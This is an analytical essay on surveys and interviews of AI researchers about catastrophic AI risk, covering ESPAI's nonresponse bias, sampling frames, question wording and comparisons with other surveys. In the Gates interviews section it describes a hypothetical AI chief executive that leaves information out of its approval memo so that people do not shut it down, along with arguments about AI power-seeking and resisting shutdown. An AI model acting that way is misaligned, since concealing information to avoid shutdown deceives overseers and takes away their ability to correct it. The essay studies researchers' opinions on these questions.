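Grace (2024) announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. A commenter, lilly, argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. In a later reply, lilly wrote that a response rate below about 70% generally raises concerns about nonresponse bias, and that the medical journals *JAMA* and *BMJ* ask for rates above 60% and 65%, respectively.

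Such thresholds are meant to limit the error that nonresponse causes in a survey's average. That error equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between the average answers of respondents and nonrespondents. If those averages differ by ten points, the error is four points at a response rate of 60% and 8.5 points at 15%. If the two groups hold the same views, nonresponse causes no error at any response rate.

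Research on actual surveys gives little support to response-rate thresholds. In *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva combined 59 studies that had measured nonresponse bias, for example by using official records that covered people who had not responded. Across 959 estimates, a survey's response rate was a poor predictor of how biased an estimate was. Much of the variation in bias was between estimates from the same survey.

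This supports AI Impacts against the claim that a 15% response rate is disqualifying in itself. It does not show that ESPAI is unbiased, and most of the surveys that Groves and Peytcheva reviewed had far higher response rates. They also found that bias varies between questions in the same survey, which makes it harder to compare premise items. Self-selection could barely affect the answers on Russell's problem but seriously distort those on power-seeking, even though the same invitation produced both samples.

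Grace and colleagues defend the rate as typical. They cite Michael Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. lilly objected that 26% is much higher than 15% and that few large surveys pay participants so well. A more basic objection is that a survey with a typical response rate can still have a typical amount of bias.

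Another commenter on the forum estimated that if researchers concerned about risk were three times as likely to respond, the true share giving a catastrophe at least a 10% chance would be about 20%, rather than the roughly 40% reported. The commenter thought a threefold effect implausibly large and would have been surprised by even a twofold one. The biggest demographic differences in response were only about 1.5-fold, and an opinion about risk should matter less when the invitation doesn't mention risk. If this one opinion doubled the response rate, many other opinions and traits presumably would too, and they cannot all have such large effects on whether someone responds.

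That argument is persuasive for people who have never heard of the survey but weaker for those who recognise the name, because their views are directly connected to it. The 2004 experiment on topic interest suggests a moderate effect is more likely than a threefold one, though it measured interest in a topic, not agreement with a claim.

The same commenter argued that self-selection distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts estimates of the level of concern. This is true if self-selection affects all questions about equally, but Groves and Peytcheva's results give no reason to assume that it does.

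### Fame, funding and refusals

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that ESPAI may have been biased toward an alarmist view. Survey methodologists do not seem to have published a detailed critique of the survey, so most of the argument has taken place in the press and on forums.

People are often suspicious of the organisers' connections. Grace and colleagues received funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on risks from AI. In the FAQ, Grace replies that she has little reason to please funders because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents to reduce nonresponse bias. In any case, a funder can affect who responds only if the people invited know or guess who it is.

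The survey's fame could have a larger effect. The first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and by 2023 many researchers had seen headlines about extinction. AI Impacts points out that the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, when far fewer people could have recognised the survey. In 2024 only four respondents mentioned Katja Grace in their written answers, although others may have recognised her without saying so.

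The 2016 comparison is good evidence that fame did not create the 5% median. It is less helpful for Russell's problem, which respondents rated as more important in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Some of that rise could be self-selection if fame attracted more worried researchers. But if those researchers believed the whole argument, they should also have raised agreement with the intelligence-explosion argument, and the share who thought it likely was 29% in both 2016 and 2023. Such an influx is therefore unlikely, though an influx of people worried only about wrong goals would fit these results.

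Sceptics may also have stayed away on purpose. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they did not want to take part. Twelve replied, and two of them said that, among their reasons, they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. They mentioned campaigns to slow AI down, and long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems".

The twelve were not a random sample of nonrespondents, and even if they had been, two out of twelve would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 48%. People annoyed by a survey have more reason to explain themselves than people who ignore the email. But a person who replies that she has no time might have found some if she cared more about AI risk.

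Grace thinks refusals of this kind could account for at most about 10% of nonrespondents and would have little effect. A calculation for 2023 supports her. In that survey, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If a tenth of nonrespondents refused for such reasons and all of them put the chance below 10%, while the rest held the same views as respondents, the true share would be 35%. The assumption about the remaining nonrespondents is the weak point, because they make up about three-quarters of everyone AI Impacts contacted.

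AI Impacts could test that assumption without collecting more responses. It knows which addresses led to a response, and could check them against the names of the thousands of people who signed two public letters about the dangers of AI in 2023. If researchers who had signed a letter responded at 30% and everyone else at 15%, concern about risk would have strongly influenced who took the survey. If both groups responded at about 15%, it would be hard to argue that worried researchers were heavily overrepresented. Unlike gender or citations, signing a letter is a measure of a person's views, though a crude one.

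## Who was invited, and what other samples say

The AI Impacts results would describe only the people on its list, even if every researcher it invited had answered. For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it listed people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2022 it invited a random half of them, because it shared the addresses with another survey. In 2023 it added people who had published at three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in a journal (JMLR), and it found addresses for 92% of the names.

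### Authors at six venues

In its FAQ, AI Impacts describes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the top machine learning conferences and JMLR as the top journal. AAAI and IJCAI often rank slightly lower but cover a wider range of AI. Choosing people by venue has the advantage that AI Impacts didn't have to decide who counts as an expert, and anyone can check the rule.

The rule leaves out engineers who train large models at companies but don't publish. It also leaves out everyone outside the field, such as economists and political scientists, and most researchers in AI ethics, policy and computer security, who have their own conferences. Specialists in language, vision or robotics are included only if they published at one of the six venues.

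The list favours recent and junior authors because it includes anyone with at least one paper in the right year. A student who is fifth author on a single paper counts as much as a professor with ten papers, and a professor who published nothing that year is left out. The median respondent had worked for only five years in their longest-held area of AI. People with decades in the field were less concerned than others, so the skew towards junior authors probably raises the survey's level of concern a little.

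AI Impacts tested whether the choice of venues mattered by comparing authors from the two original venues with authors from the four new ones. Grace and colleagues report that the two groups' forecast dates for a 50% chance of HLMI differed by 0.25 years, and those for FAOL by 6.3 years. For 35 of the 38 milestones compared, the difference was less than 0.6 years.

These differences are surprisingly small. For AI that proves publishable mathematical theorems, the two groups' dates were less than a month apart, although only about 250 people forecast each task and their answers varied widely. When Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for the same milestone, the margin of error was about seven years. The differences may be small because the table compares authors from the old venues with the full sample, as the paper's main text says. Those authors made up 58% of the sample,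 so in that case the gap between old and new venues would be about 2.4 times as large (1/0.42), at 0.6 years for HLMI and 15 years for FAOL. Even then, the choice among these six venues would matter far less than the choice between the words "tasks" and "occupations".

The comparison covers only forecasts of dates, so it doesn't show whether authors at the old and new venues agree about an intelligence explosion, Russell's problem or power-seeking, although someone might be able to check this from the published answers. It also provides no evidence about people who published at none of the six venues. A security researcher or a company engineer has less in common with NeurIPS authors than AAAI and IJCAI authors do.

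### The same conferences with another team

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent repetition of the survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They surveyed researchers who had presented at NeurIPS and ICML, and contacted some of the 2016 respondents again. Of the 2,652 people they invited, 524 took part, a response rate of 20%, close to the rate in 2016.

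They also asked respondents to divide 100% among the same five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for "extremely good" was 20%, as in 2016.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the medians of 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2023, although a small change in opinion can move a median that far. Because the 2019 median was 2%, at most half of that year's respondents gave 5% or more, compared with 58% in 2023. The margin of error on that difference of at least eight points would be six points even if only the 296 people whose forecasts Zhang and colleagues report had answered this question.

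The list of invited people can't explain much of the difference either, because both teams drew on the same two conferences. A change of opinion over time could explain it only if it lowered the median after 2016 and raised it again by 2022. The definition of human-level AI is a more plausible explanation. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 team reworded many questions, including this definition, so much of the data is not directly comparable. The 2019 definition required machines to outperform typical paid workers at almost all economically relevant tasks, rather than at every task as in ESPAI. Respondents who imagined less capable machines would have had less reason to expect extinction.

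Researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 and ESPAI's respondents in 2022 both gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060, although the surveys defined it differently.

### Language researchers and nuclear war

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in a neighbouring field, natural language processing (NLP), which develops software that handles human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. They targeted people who had written at least two papers for the field's main association, the ACL, in the previous three years. Of these 6,323 people, 327 (5%) completed the survey.

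That figure is not a response rate in the usual sense, because most of these people never received a personal invitation. Michael and colleagues advertised the survey through the ACL's mailing list, Twitter, Slack and WeChat, handed out flyers and stickers at a conference in Dublin, and sent personal emails to 568 senior authors. They gave $10 to charity for each respondent. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members.

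Respondents rated the statement that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option. Including weak answers, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Those figures add up to 100%, so they must exclude people who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to answer. The margin of error is about five percentage points.

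Some respondents commented that the comparison with nuclear war was too extreme and that they would have agreed with a milder version. The 36% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many language researchers worry about serious harm from AI. It's also hard to convert into a probability, because researchers who give such a catastrophe a 5% chance may disagree about whether that makes it "plausible".

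The other items in the same section had more support. Narrow majorities agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that understanding AGI should be a significant priority for researchers in the field. A large majority thought it plausible that automation could change society this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. So fewer respondents accepted the possibility of catastrophe than of transformative AI. The survey had no items on wrong goals or power-seeking, so it can't show at which step between the two agreement dropped.

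### The worry researchers name first

A 2024 survey by a team at University College London (UCL) seems to contradict ESPAI outright. The team announced the results in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses them further and concludes that only 3% of AI researchers put existential risk first among their worries.

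The team drew its sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It identified 165,226 people whose papers were posted there between January 2020 and February 2024 in the categories of artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, or computation and language. This frame is much wider than ESPAI's. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, and it doesn't require a paper to have been accepted by a conference. The team emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment.

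AI Impacts, which runs the competing ESPAI survey, gives the response rate for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues as 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues give their own rate as 7.6%. The 4% and 7.6% figures are both correct but measure different things.

| Who counts as a respondent | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People who opened or started the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (17.7%) |
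| People who finished it | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (14.4%) |
| People in the published analysis | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (15.0%) |

Counting only people who finished, ESPAI's response rate was 2.7 times the UCL survey's, compared with the nearly fourfold difference AI Impacts reports. The true gap may be smaller still, because ESPAI's percentages exclude addresses that bounced, while the UCL survey's are based on the whole mailing list. AI Impacts also objects that the UCL team, O'Donovan and colleagues, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. The team explains that it kept only those from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form.

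The more important difference is that the 3% comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, and some answers went into more than one. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was 16th, with 3.4%.

Respondents can name only one main worry, so the question doesn't measure how many researchers think extinction is a serious possibility. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and thinks misinformation is already damaging elections could reasonably answer "misinformation". The 2023 ESPAI shows that the two results are compatible. In that survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario, yet 38% gave an extremely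 bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

The 3% also depends on how the team drew the categories. "Alignment and control", which covers whether AI systems act in line with human values and stay under human control, accounted for 4.0%, and the loss of human agency for 1.0%. If no answer fell into more than one category, these two and the 3% would together account for 8.4%, close to the share for misinformation. Adding "advanced AI" (2.0%) and unspecified worries about safety (1.6%) would bring the total to 12%, more than the share for malicious use. In a post about the results, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says that the 3% gives an incomplete picture because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Karanam did most of the coding and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

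Other results bear more directly on steps of the argument for catastrophe. When asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The question didn't define AGI or specify a date, and "inevitable" is a stronger claim than "feasible", so this is compatible with ESPAI's finding that most researchers expect human-level AI to become feasible. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Few published results show whether people who accept one step also accept others. This one suggests that people who accept the first step are more likely to be concerned about the last, though about 95% of them named something else as their main worry.

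Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as about equal and 9% saw more risks. Most of ESPAI's respondents were similarly optimistic.

### Smaller and broader surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise three other surveys, none of which covers the whole argument. In one, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which runs the AAAI conference, received answers from 475 people in 2025. Of these, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% would prioritise an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

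The first of these results is about one route to AGI, and a researcher can reject that route while still expecting new methods to produce human-level AI. The language researchers surveyed in 2022 combined similar views, since a large majority doubted that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in their field.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 conferences. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so the sample includes some of the people ESPAI leaves out. The experts were much more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Pew asked about AI's effects on society and how governments handle them, so its results don't show whether experts expect AI systems to have the wrong goals.

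In the third survey, Luye Bao and colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists about a range of risks and benefits, with a response rate of 8%. They grouped people by their patterns of answers. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. In ESPAI, too, many respondents who expected good outcomes also gave extremely bad ones a serious chance.

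### Why the differences have no single cause

Surveys of AI researchers differ in whom they invite, who answers, what they ask and when. In mid-2022, 48% of ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 36% of respondents to the survey of language researchers called a nuclear-level catastrophe plausible. The surveys ran at nearly the same time, so the 12-point gap comes from the sample, the wording or both.

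Let y₁₁ be the result for the ESPAI sample with ESPAI's question, y₂₂ the result for the language researchers with theirs, and y₂₁ the result if the language researchers had answered ESPAI's question. Then

y₁₁ − y₂₂ = (y₁₁ − y₂₁) + (y₂₁ − y₂₂)

The first bracket is the effect of the sample and the second is the effect of the wording. Nobody has measured y₂₁. If it were 48%, the whole gap would come from wording, and if it were 36%, the whole gap would come from the sample. If it were 60%, the language researchers would be more worried than ESPAI's respondents, but the nuclear-war wording would have lowered their agreement by 24 points and hidden the difference.

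The share in ESPAI was 38% in 2023, almost the same as the 36% among language researchers a year earlier, but the agreement could be a coincidence because the two effects may cancel out.

The effect of the sample is easiest to see when different groups answer the same question, as they did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament when estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

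| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The highest median is more than twelve times the lowest, so the results can depend heavily on who answers. But the groups were small, with 15 general existential risk experts and 59 experts in the other three fields combined, and the interval for AI experts overlaps with every other group's. The participants had also volunteered for a months-long tournament, so they may not be typical of their professions.

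The UCL survey could provide a larger test of how much the choice of venues matters. ESPAI's 21,800 authors would make up at most 13% of the UCL team's sampling frame. If they were as likely to answer as the rest, about 560 of the 4,260 respondents would come from ESPAI's venues. If the team can still match answers to authors, it could compare these respondents with the other 3,700 on identically worded questions, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points.

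AI Impacts could also ask another survey team to include its questions on Russell's problem and power-seeking. A random half of that team's sample would get ESPAI's wording and the other half a new wording, which would measure the effects of wording and sampling at once.

### What recurs, step by step

The table compares ESPAI's result for each step with the closest result from another sample. Few of the questions are equivalent.

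| Step | ESPAI in 2023 | Other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is feasible | Even chance by 2047 | Even chance by 2060 (Zhang and colleagues); 51% call AGI inevitable (O'Donovan and colleagues) |
| Progress accelerates | 53% give the explosion argument about an even chance or better | No comparable result |
| Systems get the wrong goals | 54% call the problem at least "very important" | 4.0% name alignment and control as their main worry (O'Donovan and colleagues) |
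| Systems seek power | Median below "even chance" | No comparable result |
| The result is catastrophic | 38% give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance | Median 2% (Zhang and colleagues); 36% call a nuclear-level catastrophe plausible (Michael and colleagues) |
| The problem has priority now | 70% want more safety research; 31% call work on Russell's problem more valuable than other work | Narrow majority want AGI to be a significant priority in their field (Michael and colleagues) |

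Surveys of different samples repeatedly find that AI researchers expect human-level AI, although the expected dates vary. They also repeatedly find general optimism alongside a sizeable minority who take catastrophe seriously. Where surveys let researchers compare risks, they consistently rank misinformation and misuse above a loss of control.

Support for safety research also recurs in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), where Zhang and another group of colleagues report on the same 2019 survey. A strong majority of respondents thought safety research should have more priority. This finding comes from a different team but the same conferences, so it is weak evidence of what researchers elsewhere think.

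The fall in agreement between wrong goals and power-seeking rests on a single year's questionnaire and authors from six venues. The other samples neither support nor contradict it, because none of those surveys has results for both steps.

### Which experts for which step

Whether conference authors are the right people to ask depends on what the answers are for. AI researchers are the right people to ask about which premise AI researchers disagree with, even if they judge that premise badly. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that people have often claimed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Researchers' answers can disprove that claim even if they are poor forecasts.

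Many readers assume that the premise researchers doubt most is the weakest part of the argument, which makes sense only if researchers know enough about that premise to judge it. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for treating its respondents as people with privileged knowledge of the future, and prefer to ask researchers about their attitudes to their own field. Grace and colleagues partly agree. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that subject experts have often forecast poorly. But they still think that familiarity with the technology makes researchers' guesses among the most informative available.

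The case for asking conference authors is strongest for the step about AI systems having the wrong goals, because many of them choose objectives for AI systems and see what happens when an objective leaves something out. Russell applies this problem to far more capable systems, which nobody has built, but researchers can at least judge whether the basic problem is real and how hard it is to fix.

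AI researchers know what current methods can and can't do, which helps most with forecasts for the next few years. A forecast for 2060 also depends on investment, the supply of computer chips and political stability.

Judging the argument about acceleration requires knowledge of economics as well as AI, because the argument is about technological progress in general and depends on how far factories, experiments and regulation would slow that progress. ESPAI respondents disagreed widely even about the causes of progress in AI. AI Impacts asked how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs, such as funding, researchers' effort and better algorithms. Grace and colleagues found a wide range of views on every input, and so many answers of 0% and 100% that they suspect some people misunderstood the question.

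Power-seeking is a small specialism that most conference authors have never studied. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the specialists' term for the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power. If conference authors are similar, many of those who rated power-seeking unlikely may never have considered the case for it, beyond the brief version in Russell's passage that about half of them read. They could still be right, since people who build AI systems may have good practical reasons to think the systems are harmless.

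Engineers who test the most advanced systems inside companies have more direct evidence about how those systems behave, but many don't publish and so are missing from ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that this gap may grow, because companies increasingly dominate AI research and have reasons to keep it secret.

Whether power-seeking systems would cause a catastrophe depends heavily on how society responds. Governments might restrict dangerous systems early or compete to deploy them, and defences against cyberattacks or engineered viruses might or might not improve in time. Specialists in security, public health and international politics know more about these questions than the average NeurIPS author.

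The priority step combines a technical judgment with a moral one. Researchers are well placed to judge whether anyone can make progress on Russell's problem today, but they have no more authority than anyone else on how much present benefit to give up for a lower risk of extinction. If few researchers agree with this step, it could be because they consider the problem too vague to work on, or because they care more about other things.

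## Interviews and written comments

A researcher may rate power-seeking unlikely because they think that machines will never want anything, that engineers will catch the problem in time, or that 2043 is too soon. A closed-ended survey records the same answer in each case, but an interviewer can ask for the reason. Interviewers can also take one person through several steps of the argument, which ESPAI mostly can't do because it assigns questions at random.

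### Ninety-seven conversations

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations.

Gates went through the steps of the argument in rough order, making a short case for each and asking for a reaction. Gates first asked whether AI able to replace all current human jobs would ever exist. The second step was the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a system pursue what its designers intend. Gates described an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, and asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, "and this is dangerous". In the third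 step, the same AI executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves information out of the memo it sends them for approval. Gates asked about the argument that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, again adding that this is dangerous.

Seventy-three of the 97 (75%) said at some point that such advanced AI will exist. Of the 95 who responded to the argument about wrong goals, 55 (58%) accepted it, and of the 91 who responded to the argument about resisting shutdown, 55 (60%) did.

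These counts are generous because Gates's team counted people as accepting an argument if they ever called it valid, even if they rejected it at another point in the conversation. Fifty-eight people rejected the first argument, about wrong goals, at some point, and 51 rejected the second, about resisting shutdown. So at least 18 people both accepted and rejected the first argument, and at least 15 did so with the second. Without them, acceptance is at most 39% for the first and 44% for the second. Agreement doesn't fall from the first argument to the second on either count.

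The interviews also show how far the two groups overlap. Gates later sent follow-up questions to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. The team's results for those 82 imply this breakdown:

| Arguments accepted | People |
|---|---|
| Both | 30 |
| Wrong goals only | 17 |
| Resisting shutdown only | 16 |
| Neither | 19 |

A few people in the last three rows may not have answered about one of the arguments. Of the 47 people who accepted the argument about wrong goals, 36% did not accept the next one, but nearly as many people accepted the next one and not the argument about wrong goals.

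Accepting the first argument also only weakly predicted accepting the second. Of those who accepted the first, 64% accepted the second, compared with 46% of the rest, and the sample was so small that the difference could be due to chance. If ESPAI respondents' answers are as weakly related, and half of them think power-seeking is at least 50% likely, then between a fifth and a quarter would call Russell's problem at least "very important" but rate power-seeking as less than 50% likely. The true relationship may be stronger, because errors in classifying the answers would make the views look less related than they are.

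### Why interviewees said no

People who rejected the argument about wrong goals often said that researchers would solve the problem during normal development, or that companies would test systems and add safeguards before releasing them. Others said that designers would not choose an objective that caused such trouble, that humans have alignment problems too, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. The two most common objections to the argument about resisting shutdown were that designers would choose a better objective and that people or other AI systems would supervise the machine.

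These objections to the two steps are largely the same. In many of them, the objector accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a badly designed system could do harm, but denies that anyone will build and release one. The six-step argument has no separate step for whether anyone will do so, and ESPAI has no separate question about it.

This matters for the ESPAI item on whether leading systems in 2043 will take actions to attain power. Suppose a researcher thinks a carelessly designed system would try to gain power, but is confident that engineers will prevent it. She should answer "unlikely", and a reader may wrongly conclude that she doubts such a system would seek power. Evidence that testing misses this behaviour might change her answer, but another explanation of why systems would seek power would not, because she already accepts that point.

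Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI than about AI with the wrong goals, and 11 considered advanced AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

### Persuasion and politeness

Gates was gently arguing for a view, and people tend to agree with someone who is friendly to them. Gates asked 58 interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes, though Gates tended to skip this question with people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Thirty people said at some point that human-level AI would never exist, and nine of them also gave a date for it. In the four of these nine transcripts that the team checked, the date came later in the conversation. Five or six months after the interviews, 42 of 82 people said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

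Some researchers had presumably heard a good argument for the first time, while others may have agreed out of politeness. Either way, 58% and 60% probably overstate how many would have accepted the claims without an interviewer present. Comparing the two percentages is safer, since Gates argued for both claims. But the shutdown argument always came second, after Gates and the researcher had had time to build a rapport, which may have raised its share a little.

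Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and that this favoured sociable people who had time, liked talking about their work or wanted the payment. The invitation mentioned the risks of AI, unlike ESPAI's. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of the sorting.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the disagreement?

Researchers may reject the argument because they have never encountered a serious version of it. Field investigated this possibility in the survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from an AI safety fellowship that Field also attended.

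Field drew nine statements from 42 of Gates's transcripts, so the survey puts numbers on objections that researchers had raised in conversation. Six of the nine bear on the argument for catastrophe:

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
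| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

About half of the respondents agreed with the second statement, which is close to the power-seeking premise. Unlike ESPAI's item, it gives no date, and its agree-or-disagree format may have raised agreement.

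Respondents also rated how well they knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power. In the detailed results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term.

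People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 23 people knew the term that well, so the margin of error on this difference is about 21 percentage points.

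The largest gap was for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew this term well or fairly well thought we can always turn off misbehaving AIs, compared with 41% of the others. But the 15% is about four people out of 26. If all ten or so safety researchers knew the term and none of them thought this, then four of the other 16 people who knew it did, or 25%, and the remaining gap between 25% and 41% could be due to chance.

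A correlation also doesn't show that learning about the subject makes people worry, since worried people have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also ran an experiment that could help separate the two explanations, giving each respondent one of four texts at random. One was by Stuart Russell, and another was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents' concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

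Gates's interviews suggest that unfamiliarity with AI alignment is rarely the main obstacle to accepting the argument about wrong goals. Of the 55 people who accepted it, 30 had never heard of alignment. About 54% of those who had not heard of alignment accepted the argument, compared with about 63% of those who had. In both groups, most rejections came after Gates had explained the argument.

### What researchers doubt about acceleration

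Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about an intelligence explosion, which Gates did not. Seven of the 25 had published on the subject, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company.

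Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from running the experiments, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One lab researcher expected gradual change and thought others were wrong to imagine a single day when someone gets self-improvement to work.

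A person can believe in the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion and still expect computing power and experiments to hold it back. This helps to explain why Grace and colleagues found a median of "about even chance" for the intelligence-explosion argument alongside low forecasts for the first two years after HLMI.

Twenty of the 25 participants called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 of those who doubted explosive growth held this view. The main reasons were that faster research would amplify every other risk (18 transcripts) and that institutions and human understanding would fall behind (17). Neither reason requires progress to become ten times faster within five years. Disagreement with ESPAI's version of the acceleration step is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers think acceleration is dangerous.

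Field and colleagues also found that most researchers at leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Industry researchers were less likely than academics to answer the 2023 ESPAI, so its figures on acceleration may be lower than a balanced sample would give.

Social pressure can also discourage researchers from supporting the argument openly. One PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while researchers at companies said their leaders encouraged such discussions. Academics may therefore express more doubt about the argument in public than they feel in private. An anonymous survey reduces this bias better than an interview does.

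The counts come from 25 people recruited in these ways, so they are not estimates for the whole field. The first author developed the categories alone, and the team used the AI model Claude to classify participants' positions for the charts. Field and colleagues describe two smaller studies that focused on bottlenecks and forecasts, one by Owen with eight researchers and one by Leibowich and colleagues with five.

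### Catastrophes other than extinction

AI Impacts also collected written comments from random subsets of respondents on some of their answers. In the FAQ, Grace reports that some mentioned risks other than extinction, and that a number described similarly bad or disempowering outcomes. She doesn't say how many, and the FAQ gives no examples of the catastrophes people pictured in the think-aloud tests.

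The direct questions ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who answers 10% might be assigning 1% to extinction and 9% to disempowerment, or the reverse. Grace acknowledges that the share for literal extinction is unclear and that some evidence suggests it is low. A headline about a 10% chance of extinction could therefore be far wrong, even if every respondent understood the question and answered it honestly.

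The broad wording also weakens the connection between the catastrophe item and the earlier steps. A government could use obedient AI systems to make its rule permanent. The systems would do exactly what their owners want and seek no power for themselves, but most of humanity would be permanently disempowered. A respondent who gives this a 9% chance, and a catastrophe caused by systems with the wrong goals a 1% chance, should answer 10% on the catastrophe item. She can do so and still reject both the wrong-goals premise and the power-seeking premise without contradicting herself.

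When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent wrote that the danger lay in slow harms to society, such as inequality and more military confrontation, and another said that unethical corporations were a more pressing risk than an evil AI. AI Impacts could measure how common such views are by asking one random group of respondents to estimate the probabilities of extinction and disempowerment separately, and to split each estimate by whether the main cause is AI systems or the people using them.

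### Whether agreement falls at the same step

In Gates's interviews, agreement does not fall between wrong goals and power-seeking. The difference is one person among the 82 in the breakdown above, or about one percentage point, with a margin of error of 14 points. There could still be a moderate fall, but these interviews are hard to reconcile with ESPAI, where agreement falls by at least 36 points if calling Russell's problem "moderately important" counts as accepting it.

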